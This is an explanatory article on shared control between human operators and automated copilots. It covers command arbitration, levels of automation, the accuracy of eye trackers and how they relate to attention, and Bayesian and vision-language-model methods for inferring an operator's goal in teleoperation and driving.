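# Shared control between human operators and AI copilots: gaze, intent, authority and override

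## What shared control is

In shared control, a person and an automated system control a machine at the same time and in the same task. The person, called the operator, can be a pilot, a driver, or a teleoperator, who works a robot from a distance. The automated system, called the copilot, issues its own commands or alters the operator's. Engineers have built such systems for aircraft, cars, drones, wheelchairs, surgical instruments and robot arms.

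In the simplest case, an operator with little use of her hands moves a robot arm with a joystick. A cup is ahead of the gripper and to the left, and a bottle is ahead and to the right. She wants the cup. The copilot gets the position of both objects from a camera but has no direct information about which one she wants. She pushes the joystick forward, the copilot also sends a command, and the arm's movement depends on both.

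Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, built assistance of this kind for grasping objects and for picking up bites of food with a fork. An operator might want help with the feeding task because the joystick had only two axes, so steering all the arm's movements meant switching between three modes. The researchers also give two reasons for not simply asking the operator to name the goal. Goals often form a continuum (where exactly to put a glass down, how large a bite to cut), and earlier studies suggested that explicit instructions made the collaboration less effective. The copilot therefore has to infer the goal from what the operator does.

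*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers wanted to operate robots in space. Signal delays made it impractical for a person on the ground to guide every movement, and no robot of the time could work there reliably alone. Among the 195 papers surveyed from 2020 to 2024, the most common uses were assistive robots (49 papers), general object handling (46) and medicine (35). Many researchers instead write "shared autonomy", a term that dates from the early 1990s, and the survey treats the two as interchangeable.

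### The control loop

The operator and copilot work in a loop that repeats many times a second. Both observe the machine and its surroundings. The operator gives a command, u_h, through a control such as a joystick or wheel, and the copilot computes its own command, u_c. A rule turns these into a single applied command, u, which goes to the motors. The machine moves, and the loop starts again.

Engineers call the rule in the middle arbitration, because it decides how much each party's command counts. In its plainest form it is a weighted average:

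u = (1 − γ) u_h + γ u_c

The weight γ (gamma) is the assistance level, the copilot's share of the command. At γ = 0 the operator steers alone, and at γ = 1 the copilot does. Suppose the operator pushes the arm straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, while the copilot, aiming at the cup, commands 8 centimetres ahead and 4 to the left each second. At γ = 0.25, the arm moves 9.5 centimetres ahead and 1 to the left each second. If the copilot were aiming at the bottle instead, the arm would drift to the right at the same rate. This averaging is the simplest of several blending methods. Most of the interesting designs change γ from moment to moment.

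The commands can be combined in software, as they are here, or in the operator's hands. In haptic shared control, a motor in the wheel or stick adds the copilot's force to the operator's, so she can feel what the copilot is doing and push back. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) make it an axiom of good design that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without having to infer it from the machine's motion. A plain joystick doesn't meet this standard, because the operator reaching for the cup notices the copilot's contribution only when she sees the arm drift.

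### Sharing, trading and supervising

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished sharing control, in which the human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, in which they work on it at different times. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had already described supervisory control in 1967 as an arrangement in which the operator sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches them by itself. The table lists these alongside the two extremes.

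| Form | Who commands the motion | Flying | Driving | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The operator | A pilot flies a light aircraft by hand | A driver steers with no assistance | A remote arm copies the movements of the operator's hand |
| Shared control | Both at once | A pilot steers together with Air-Guardian, a research copilot that monitors the pilot's gaze | A motor in the wheel nudges the car towards the lane centre while the driver steers | Operator and copilot both move the arm towards the cup |
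| Traded control | One at a time | An autopilot holds the course until the pilot disconnects it | A car drives itself in a motorway jam, then asks the driver to resume | An arm follows a planned path to an object, then returns to the operator's control |
| Supervisory control | The machine, towards goals the operator sets | A crew enters a route, watches the flight computer follow it and can step in | A remote supervisor picks a way round an obstacle and the car drives it | An operator clicks on an object and the arm plans and makes the reach |
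| Full autonomy | The machine, with nobody to step in | A drone flies home after losing its radio link | A driverless car runs with no driver and no remote help | None: an arm without an operator is no longer teleoperated |

The boundaries between supervisory, traded and shared control are easiest to see where two products do the same job. Abbink and colleagues describe two robots that cut bone for joint replacements. ROBODOC is an example of supervisory control, because the surgeon chooses the implant and its position beforehand, then watches the machine mill the bone and can abort. The RIO arm is an example of shared control, because the surgeon moves the cutter by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region. In cars, adaptive cruise control is traded control, because the system keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver takes a foot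 off the pedal. A haptic gas pedal can use the same sensors but shares control by turning the distance into a force under the driver's foot. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers in dense traffic around Minneapolis–Saint Paul preferred the pedal, mainly because the cruise control of the day switched off below 40 miles an hour and they tired of switching it back on.

Traded and supervisory control overlap, since an operator who has handed over the steering usually supervises the copilot during its turn. Shared control is more clearly defined, at least under the strict definition of Abbink and colleagues. Both parties must carry perception through to action, which excludes a lane-departure beep because it only informs the driver. Each party must also be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances, which excludes some military aircraft that no pilot could fly without the stabilising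 computer. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that the pilot and computer in such an aircraft do act simultaneously, but on different tasks.

One vehicle can also combine several forms of control. A driver with a haptic steering wheel and ordinary cruise control shares control of the steering with the automation and trades control of the speed. Replacing the cruise control with a haptic pedal makes control of both shared, while turning the cruise control off makes control of the speed manual.

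Published work does not use these terms consistently, and de Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists call any imperfect automation with a human in it "shared control". Two papers from 2026 have "shared autonomy" in their titles but describe systems that trade control, in the terms used here. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a simulated quadrotor whose altitude either a human or an autopilot controls, never both. The human is "on the loop", watching and able to take over, whereas shared control would keep the human "in the loop", giving a command at every step. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a two-armed teleoperation system with 30 people. The system uses face video, heart signals and arm movements to estimate whether the operator is frustrated or tired.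 If that state persists, it moves one arm along a planned path while the operator keeps guiding the other. The operator and the system are then active at the same time, but each arm follows only one of them. Results from either paper therefore provide little evidence about what happens when two commands mix.

The choice between sharing and trading control depends largely on how much time the operator has to take over. Trading frees the operator to attend to something else, provided that the copilot recognises every situation it cannot handle and gives notice early enough. Mercedes-Benz met that condition in 2021 by restricting its system to certain motorway sections and to speeds up to 60 km/h, so that it could give the driver ten seconds' warning. No system can guarantee that much warning in city traffic. In an article written as a debate among themselves, De Winter and colleagues discuss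 a simulator study in which the sensors failed just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had handed over the steering left the road. The article's argument for trading is that such failures are rare and that drivers who share control still make human errors. De Winter and colleagues conclude in favour of traded control in simple surroundings, shared control in moderately complex ones and manual driving in the hardest. This is plausible, but the curves they draw for it are hypothetical, and they knew of only a few experiments that had directly compared sharing and trading.

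### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank are better known for their ten levels of automation than for the distinction between sharing and trading. The levels run from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10). The computer presents all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the human every time (7), on request (8) or if it decides to (9). The six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars also form a one-dimensional scale.

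In the cup scene, the copilot slightly changes the arm's movement many times a second while the operator keeps steering. This fits none of the ten levels, because they describe how two parties handle a single decision, and shared control has no single decision to approve or veto. At one level, for example, the copilot would propose the cup and wait for a yes, and at another it would fetch the cup and report afterwards.

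Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more generally that a single scale from human control to automation forces designers to believe that more of one means less of the other. He puts the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time; a piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts is high on both, and he thinks designers of complex systems should usually aim for that combination. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and uses it to sort failures into over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman supports the scheme with examples but no measurements, and it includes no method for scoring a given design. Others have also criticised the old scale, however. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people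 had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a basis for planning development.

The same objection does not apply to the assistance level γ, because γ measures shares of the command rather than control over the outcome. Any share the copilot gains, the operator loses, but she may still gain control over the outcome. An operator with a tremor who wants the cup may grasp it more reliably at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0 if the copilot is aiming at it too. If the copilot is aiming at the bottle, the same assistance level works against her. γ also cannot distinguish supervisory control from full autonomy, because the machine issues the whole command in both.

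A single number also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A copilot might do nearly all the gathering and analysis but leave the movement mostly to the operator. The single scale is still used as shorthand. Hagenow and colleagues, for example, place shared control between manual operation and full autonomy. This correctly describes how much the robot does by itself, but leaves open how well the operator gets what she wants.

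### What a copilot has to judge

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) follows a common division of the copilot's work into intent detection, which estimates the operator's goal, and arbitration, which mixes in help towards that goal. A copilot that tracks the operator's eyes must first infer what she is attending to. She may look at a bottle because she wants it, or because the robot arm is about to knock it over.

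The copilot next forms a belief about what she wants, which is a probability for each possible goal, say 0.7 for the cup and 0.3 for the bottle. It then decides whether to act on that belief, and how strongly. It can sometimes act without being certain. Javdani and colleagues observe of a similar layout that while the gripper is still well short of both objects, moving forward helps whichever one she wants. Once the gripper is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and a wrong guess delays her.

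Even a copilot that judges well will sometimes disagree with the operator. De Winter and colleagues describe a car whose software starts to overtake while the driver means to stay in lane, so the driver and the steering wheel push against each other. Better prediction makes such conflicts rarer, but no system predicts intentions perfectly, so some will remain and somebody must have the authority to resolve them.

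The operator has to know when she can rely on the copilot, and researchers have been slow to help her judge this. Abbink and colleagues admit that researchers, themselves included, have mostly tested shared control in the conditions they designed it for, where its limits do not show. The trials are also small. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and among studies with more than two the median was ten.

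## What an eye tracker shows about attention

An eye tracker estimates where a person's eyes are pointing. A copilot also has to judge what the operator is attending to, whether she has noticed a hazard and what she means to do next. These judgements can be wrong even when the eye tracker's estimate is accurate.

### From an image of the eye to a point in the scene

Most eye trackers film the eye under infrared light. In the usual arrangement, which *RELAY* (2025) describes, little of the light that enters the pupil returns to the camera, so the pupil appears as a dark disc. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects some of the light as a small bright spot. Software finds the centres of the pupil and the spot in every frame. The pupil moves relative to the spot when the eye turns, but the two move together when the head shifts. *Eye-tracking control of an adjustable electric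 bed* gives this as the reason the method works despite some head movement.

Converting these positions into a place on a screen takes a calibration. Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, describe the common procedure, in which the operator looks at a series of markers, often five, nine or thirteen, whose positions the software already holds. The software then fits an equation. A typical one for the horizontal position is

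x = a₀ + a₁p + a₂q + a₃p² + a₄q² + a₅pq

where p and q are the horizontal and vertical distances between pupil and reflection, and the calibration supplies the six coefficients. A second equation gives the vertical position. Each person needs her own coefficients, because eyes differ in the bulge of the cornea and in how the pupil lines up with the fovea, the small patch of the retina with the sharpest vision, as *Using Smooth Pursuit Calibration for Difficult-to-Calibrate Participants* explains. The operator then looks at a further set of markers, and the average distance between these and the estimated gaze positions is the tracker's error.

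Identifying what a driver is looking at takes several extra steps because the driver sees a changing scene through a windscreen. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two ordinary cameras, one facing the driver and one facing the road. A neural network estimates two gaze angles from the image of the face. The software adds three numbers for head position and three for head orientation, and a calibrated equation turns all eight into a point in the road image. Another network divides that image into regions such as cars, people, signs, road and sky, and the software picks the object the driver is most likely looking at.

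The last step is to work out which object the driver is looking at. A small error can move the gaze point off a pedestrian and onto the road, so Cao and colleagues score each object instead of simply choosing the one under the point. The score falls exponentially with the object's distance from the gaze point and is multiplied by a weight for the type of object: 1.5 for a person, 1.0 for the road, 0.5 for the sky. The weights have more influence when several objects are close together. If the only candidates are the road and one pedestrian, their laboratory settings imply that a gaze point on the road within about half a degree of the pedestrian counts as a look at the pedestrian. In the laboratory test, nine people looked at objects that the researchers highlighted. The full method correctly identified 97% of the cars, people, bicycles, signs and lights, compared with 68% using distance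 alone. Accuracy for the background also rose. However, the weights are based on the assumption that drivers look at what matters, which is wrong for the inattentive drivers that a copilot checking for inattention needs to detect.

### Fixations and saccades

The eyes rest on one place for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Most software tells the two apart by the speed of the eye. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that used this method while people watched a robot arm on a screen and steered it with a game controller. The software calculates speed by dividing the angle between consecutive gaze samples by the time between them. Samples that stay below 30 degrees per second for at least 100 milliseconds form a fixation. The software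 drops the rest because the visual system suppresses most of its input during a saccade, so whatever the gaze sweeps across is weak evidence of what the operator wants.

Suppose a tracker takes 60 samples a second. The filter's speed limit then lets the gaze move up to half a degree between samples, and a fixation must last about six samples. If the operator looks at the cup for twelve samples, at the bottle for four and then at the cup again, the filter records a fixation on the cup but discards the look at the bottle because it was too short.

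Jitter affects this sorting, but a constant error, such as a gaze point that always lands a degree too low, doesn't, because it shifts every sample equally. Among 15 trackers that Hooge and colleagues compared, the makers' figures for the typical jump between samples during a fixation ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 degrees. At the upper end, noise alone could sometimes exceed the half-degree limit. The time limit is also partly a convention. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) accepted glances of just over 60 milliseconds in one of its driving experiments, and would have counted the look at the bottle.

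### How accurate the measurement is

The makers of the same 15 trackers report errors of 0.3 to 0.75 degrees, but they test under favourable conditions. An error of half a degree is about 9 millimetres at one metre and 44 centimetres at 50 metres. This is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at the cup or the bottle, but not always which of two distant pedestrians a driver is looking at.

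Hooge and colleagues attribute part of the error to the pupil, whose centre can shift as it widens or narrows. They had three experienced participants, all co-authors, stare at one point while the screen around it alternated between white and black. The tracker registered gaze shifts of up to 2.5 or 3 degrees in two of them and 1.5 degrees in the third. In a separate test of repeated fixations, correcting for pupil size reduced the area over which the fixations scattered by 22 to 50%. A driver entering a tunnel experiences a similar change of light, so a calibration done in daylight may be inaccurate there.

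Head movement also limits eye trackers. The desk-mounted tracker in *Eye‐Tracking Analysis in Surface‐Guided Radiation Therapy Positioning* works while the head stays within a space about 32 centimetres wide, 23 high and 35 deep. More cameras help. Hebbar, Pashilkar and Biswas (2021), in *Using Eye Tracker to Evaluate Cockpit Design*, fitted four cameras and three infrared lamps in a flight simulator and cite an accuracy of half a degree after about ten minutes of calibration. They still had to discard three of 22 ordinary flights because of dim light and mismatched clocks.

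The figures are worse on real roads. In the laboratory, Cao and colleagues' system had a mean error of 0.38 degrees after calibration for each person. They then ran it on recordings of 28 people driving in traffic, using 30% of the frames in each recording to calibrate. It identified the right object in 80% of the frames in which the driver was looking at a car, person, bicycle, sign or traffic light. Nearly all of those objects were cars, however, and the figure for traffic lights and signs was about 47%. Cao and colleagues attribute this lower figure partly to the low resolution of the road images, in which a distant light covers only a few pixels.

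Those results depend on calibrating for each recording. Sharma and Chakraborty (2026), in *SGAP-Gaze*, tested a network on six drivers from the same collection who were not in its training data, and the mean error was 6 degrees, or about 5 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They also recorded 35 professional drivers in the Indian city of Kanpur. On those recordings, a version that also used the road image had a mean error of 83 pixels when drivers looked at the centre of the view, but about 330 to 350 pixels at the far left and right, in an image 1,280 pixels wide. Drivers look ahead most of the time, so the network had few sideways glances to learn from. Those glances matter a great deal when a copilot has to detect whether the driver has checked a side road. The largest errors came with motion blur, poor light, blinks and sunlight reflecting off the glasses that recorded the drivers' true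 gaze.

There is less evidence from aircraft, and it is older. In *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays*, Murthy, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020) put eye-tracking glasses on a pilot in a Hawk, a two-seat jet trainer. The gaze error stayed under 5 degrees up to +3G, when the pilot feels three times as heavy as normal, and grew at +5G and in inverted flight at −1G. An error of 5 degrees is about 6 centimetres on a panel 70 centimetres away, so the glasses could show whether the pilot was looking at the panel or the window, but often not which dial the pilot was looking at.

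Missing data was the larger problem. On two flights of nearly an hour each, more than half of the gaze samples were faulty. One of the flights involved only gentle turns, so high G can't be the main cause. Murthy and colleagues blame bright light on the eyes and the narrow vertical range of the glasses, which lost the pilot's gaze when he looked down at the displays without lowering his head. A copilot that treated missing gaze as inattention would have wrongly flagged him as inattentive while he was reading his instruments.

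The same researchers tested the effect of vibration in a transport aircraft, where three air force pilots selected targets on a tablet by looking at them. The pilots found this hard during take-off and landing. They preferred a version that picked the target nearest to the gaze point, with which they selected a target in under two seconds on average, both on the ground and in the air.

### Gaze, attention, awareness and intention

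Gaze is the direction of the eyes. Attention selects some of what is in view for fuller processing, awareness is what a person has noticed and could in principle report, and intention is what she means to do. An eye tracker measures only gaze, but it is useful because gaze is usually correlated with the other three. Cao and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers' gaze came within 2 degrees of relevant road users more often than of irrelevant ones (72.8% against 27.8%).

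People can also attend to something without looking at it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues showed online participants a cross for a fifth of a second and asked which of its arms was longer. On the fourth round, an unexpected red line appeared off to one side at the same time as the cross, so participants had hardly any time to look at it. About 71% of them said afterwards that they had noticed something unusual. An operator may likewise notice the bottle at the edge of her view while her gaze stays on the cup.

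Peripheral vision also helps people keep track of things they have looked away from. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* describes a simulator that changed the scene on one side of a junction while the driver looked towards the other. Drivers with normal sight missed some of the changes. Drivers who had lost the same half of the visual field in both eyes were more likely to miss them, even if they seemed to scan well enough to compensate. Two drivers with identical gaze records can therefore differ in what they have noticed.

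The eyes do give slight signs of this hidden attention. *Magic and cognition*, a 2026 review, reports that microsaccades, tiny eye movements within a fixation, reflect where spectators direct their attention while a magician misleads them. A dashboard camera with an error of several degrees is unlikely to detect movements this small.

How long a glance lasts is also hard to interpret. Hebbar and colleagues found that an experienced pilot spent less time looking at the main displays and the outside view than two test engineers did, and took this to mean that he read them faster. They studied only these three people and say more flights are needed to confirm the finding. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes a study in which experienced car drivers looked at approaching motorcycles for much less time than novices or drivers who also rode motorcycles.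 The researchers in that study gave the opposite interpretation, proposing that the experienced drivers moved on before realising what they had looked at. A brief glance could reflect either skill or an oversight, and a minimum glance time can't distinguish between them.

### Looking without seeing

Some drivers pull out of a junction into the path of a motorcycle that was in plain view. Crash researchers call this "looked but failed to see". Robbins and colleagues studied it with a real car inside a projection dome. In their third experiment, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers found the distance at which each driver would pull out in front of approaching traffic half the time, then had vehicles approach from both sides at that distance. When the driver began to pull out, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what had been approaching.

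In an experiment by Robbins and colleagues, 16 drivers failed to report a motorcycle and three failed to report a car. Eleven of the 16 had looked at the motorcycle, and their glances at it were about as long as on another trial in which they did report one. But when they failed to report the motorcycle, they pulled out an average of 2.2 seconds after last looking at it, compared with 1.0 second when they reported it, and they turned their heads more often in between. The researchers suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle but forgot it while searching the rest of the junction. Two earlier experiments, each testing 30 drivers, also found more failures for motorcycles than for cars (14 against 4, and 8 against 1), but couldn't establish exactly where the drivers had looked.

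Eleven drivers is a small number, and the researchers counted a look whenever a 1-degree circle around the gaze point touched the motorcycle, so some drivers may have looked just beside it. The result also doesn't prove that the drivers forgot the motorcycle, because a driver who never registered it would give the same answer. But it suggests that a copilot shouldn't treat a look as permanent proof of awareness, especially after the driver has searched elsewhere.

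People may also see more than they report. Nartker and colleagues asked participants who denied noticing the red line which side it had been on, and 63.6% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if about a quarter of them knew and the rest guessed. Across five experiments with 25,000 people, participants also tended to answer "no" when unsure. Awareness seems to come in degrees, so it is a simplification for a copilot to classify each hazard as seen or unseen.

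Other drivers see the hazard and still don't act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag about three seconds away, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object with their eyes on it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object, although the researchers had told them about the car's limits. An eye tracker would have shown that they were looking at the hazard, but not that they didn't intend to steer.

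Steady eyes on the road can also mean that the driver is thinking of something else. *The dual system model of distraction* describes the usual explanation, load theory, in which a demanding mental task leaves too little capacity to process other things in view. In the track experiment, gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road was one of three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing. A simple eyes-on-road measure would score a driver with this pattern as highly attentive. Looking away was still the more common warning sign, since 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead.

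Automation can also weaken the link between gaze and intention. When a person steers by hand, her gaze guides her hands, so it gives some notice of where she will turn. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) cites research showing that this link breaks down when the car steers, and that drivers in one experiment looked further ahead than when they steered by hand. A copilot trained on the gaze of people steering alone may therefore misinterpret the gaze of the same people once it starts to help. These findings come from cars that did all the steering, so it is uncertain how much the link weakens when driver and copilot steer together.

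## Inferring what the operator intends

An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at a bottle, but the copilot still has to estimate whether she wants it. Engineers call this intent inference. The copilot usually starts with an estimate of her goal and revises it whenever she moves the joystick or her eyes.

### Revising a belief

The standard tool is a Bayesian filter. Its designer lists the possible goals, here the cup and the bottle, and gives each a starting probability, the prior. The designer also needs a likelihood for each kind of evidence, which is the probability that the operator would push the joystick this way, or look at that object, if she had a given goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

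P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(evidence | g) × P(g)

The sum runs over all the listed goals g. The result then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

For the joystick, most designers assume that the operator is noisily rational. She tends to choose commands that serve her goal, but she makes mistakes, and she makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In symbols,

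P(u_h | g) ∝ exp(−β × C_g(u_h))

where C_g(u_h) is the cost of command u_h to someone who wants goal g, such as the time it adds before the arm arrives. The number β sets how consistent she is. Suppose she has only two commands to choose from and the worse one costs one unit more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, at β = 1 she picks the better command 73% of the time, and at β = 3 she picks it 95% of the time. The grasping and feeding system of Javdani and colleagues rests on this model with β equal to 1, as Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, explain.

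Gaze needs a different likelihood, because looking at the wrong object has almost no consequences for the operator. Designers can estimate this likelihood from gaze recordings of people whose goals are known.

Suppose the operator in the cup scene pushes the joystick forward and slightly left, then looks at the bottle. The calculation below uses invented likelihoods.

| | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
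| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the joystick command | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood of a fixation on the bottle | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product of the three | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| New belief (product divided by 0.17, the sum of both) | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The belief shifts towards the bottle because the fixation is three times as likely if she wants the bottle, whereas the joystick command is only 1.25 times as likely if she wants the cup. If the same command and fixation recur, the probability that she wants the bottle rises to 0.85, and if they recur again, it rises to 0.93.

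Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that joystick input and gaze are independent given the goal. Aronson and Admoni also make this assumption, but it can only be approximately true, since people use their eyes to guide their hands.

A worse mistake is to treat successive gaze samples as independent. At 60 samples a second, a glance of a sixth of a second yields ten samples. If each one counts as new evidence at three to one, the odds on the bottle become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.99998. Yet the operator has looked at the bottle only once. Whatever drew her eyes there for the first sample, whether she wanted the bottle or was checking that the arm would clear it, also explains the other nine. A single fixation justifies a belief of 0.75. The false certainty is also hard to undo, because it would take 50 joystick readings in favour of the cup to bring the belief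 in the bottle back below one half. (Successive readings from a joystick held still are not independent either.)

The first remedy is to group the samples into fixations, as Aronson and Admoni do. A long fixation may still deserve more weight than a short one, but within limits. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni counted a fixation once for every 250 milliseconds it lasted, up to three times. In the example, that cap would hold the belief at 0.96 however long she stared.

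### What gaze adds to the joystick

Gaze is attractive as evidence of intent because people usually look at an object before their hand reaches it. Aronson and Admoni cite a sandwich-making study in which people fixated on the target for 87% of their reaching movements. Joystick commands, by contrast, don't distinguish between two goals until those goals require different movements.

However, people look around differently when they operate a robot. Aronson and colleagues analysed recordings of people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm and spear one of three marshmallows. The operators mostly watched the arm, and only 16% of their fixations landed on a possible target. In 10% of the 64 trials, they never looked at a marshmallow.

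The researchers therefore used the order of the fixations as well as their number. For each of the three goals, they trained a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of fixations as the product of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical fixations. Given a new sequence, they chose the goal whose model made it most probable. By the end of a trial, this method picked the right marshmallow 67% of the time, compared with 58% for counting fixations, 53% for the joystick and 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59%, almost erasing its lead over counting, when it was tested only on people whose data had not been used in training. Predictions from gaze also seemed to settle on the right answer earlier than those from the joystick, but only nine trials were suitable for measuring this with the joystick. The two kinds of prediction did not tend to fail on the same trials, so designers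 could use each to make up for some of the other's errors.

That study used recordings, so nobody received help based on the predictions. A prediction can be accurate and early and still make no difference to the assistance. Aronson and Admoni worked out when it should matter. They measured the copilot's performance by its regret, which is how much worse its action is than the best action for the operator's true goal. For two goals and an operator who follows the noisy-rationality model with β = 1, they derived the bound

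expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of possible actions, and R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest regrets that a wrong action can bring. The bound applies once R_min is large enough. With two actions and a regret of 5 for the wrong one, it comes to about 0.03. The reason is that the operator rarely makes a mistake that would cost her a lot, so her joystick reveals the goal in just the situations where the copilot most needs it.

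The argument fails when the controls prevent the operator from giving the best command. With a two-axis joystick, she can move the arm only in the directions that the current mode allows. She may push straight ahead whichever object she wants, even though the arm itself could move forward and sideways at once. That command is the best one available to her, but it doesn't indicate which object she wants. Her gaze could supply that information.

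Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people, who set up a laptop, joystick and eye tracker at home and steered a robot arm in the laboratory over the internet to grasp one of two cups. People generally began by moving the gripper forward and tilting it level, which both cups required. A copilot that had identified the intended cup could meanwhile move the gripper sideways and rotate it to fit the handle. Each person completed four trials with predictions from the joystick, four with predictions from gaze and four with both.

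The researchers analysed 47 trials that combined gaze and joystick input. Gaze yielded a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of them, later in nine and never in 17. The trials with early predictions were shorter than joystick-only trials and needed less joystick input. Across all the combined trials, though, adding gaze brought no detectable improvement in time or effort. People took longest with gaze alone.

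The benefit of early gaze is plausible but not fully established. The researchers sorted the trials by gaze afterwards, so some of the advantage could come from people who had decided sooner and would have been quicker anyway. In favour of the researchers' explanation, sideways assistance started earlier in the trials with early gaze, while forward assistance, which needed no prediction, was the same in all trials.

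Other experiments that Aronson and Admoni review had equally mixed results. In one, a serving robot performed better when it responded to people's gaze as they chose from a menu. In another, the robot's motion predicted the operator's task more accurately than gaze did, and combining the two brought no overall gain. Gaze seems most useful as an occasional early clue, with the joystick as the main evidence.

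### Vision-language models and robot policies

A Bayesian filter works only with the goals and likelihoods that its designer supplies. Since 2025, several groups have instead used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to infer the operator's goal. These models have learned from their training data what people commonly do with everyday objects. In the systems described below, the robot moves autonomously once the goal is settled, so they use traded or supervisory control rather than blending commands. Their results are still relevant to how well software can infer a goal.

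*Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMMA, a system that infers what a person wearing eye-tracking glasses wants a robot to do. The software puts numbered dots on an image from the robot's camera wherever the person's gaze stays for at least two seconds. A vision-language model then identifies the objects near the dots and infers what the person probably wants done with them. The model can't simply follow the order of the looks. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, for example, the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the milk. The best model, Gemini Pro, identified the intended task in 94% of 30 tabletop scenes and in 73% of 45 more varied scenes, where it chose from a list of instructions.

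Six students then used GAMMA for four tasks, such as moving a plant out from under a lamp. They also did the tasks with a panel of on-screen buttons, each of which moved the arm while they looked at it. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time, but four of the six preferred the panel, citing its more direct control and greater consistency. GAMMA usually inferred the goal correctly but then often failed at the grasp, and the students could not correct the arm as it moved. Six able-bodied students are too few to establish a general preference, but their reasons suggest that correct inference does not make up for losing the ability to intervene.

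*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested on a humanoid robot, feeds the operator's gaze into the robot's control policy. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. When the operator speaks a keyword, the software identifies the object she is looking at, finds the same object in the robot's view and outlines it. It also passes the object's position and appearance to the part of the network that generates movements. For finer choices, such as whether to hold a hammer by its handle or its head, it adds a bright spot where she looked.

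Over ten tasks that required choosing among objects, with 50 trials each, the gaze-guided robot went for the intended object 93% of the time and completed the task 89% of the time. The best of three versions that relied on verbal descriptions achieved 68% and 46%. The gap was widest when the objects were hard to tell apart in words. With several similar pieces of bread, for example, the robot chose correctly 98% of the time using gaze, against 40% using descriptions. This is good evidence that pointing out an object works better than describing it. The experiment did not include other ways of pointing, such as clicking on a screen, so it isn't evidence for gaze in particular.

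Some work on gaze and robot policies does not involve the operator's intent. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a policy to concentrate on the parts of an image where people would probably look. This raised its success rate on one set of simulated tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%. The trained robot receives no gaze data from its operator, so the method may improve how the robot perceives the scene, but it does not help the robot infer what the operator wants.

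Other systems do not use gaze and instead infer the goal from what the operator has made the robot do so far. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes Casper, a system in which one vision-language model lists plausible next actions and another uses recent camera images and robot positions to pick the most likely one. Casper runs this selection several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The operator can keep steering until they accept or decline with a key press.

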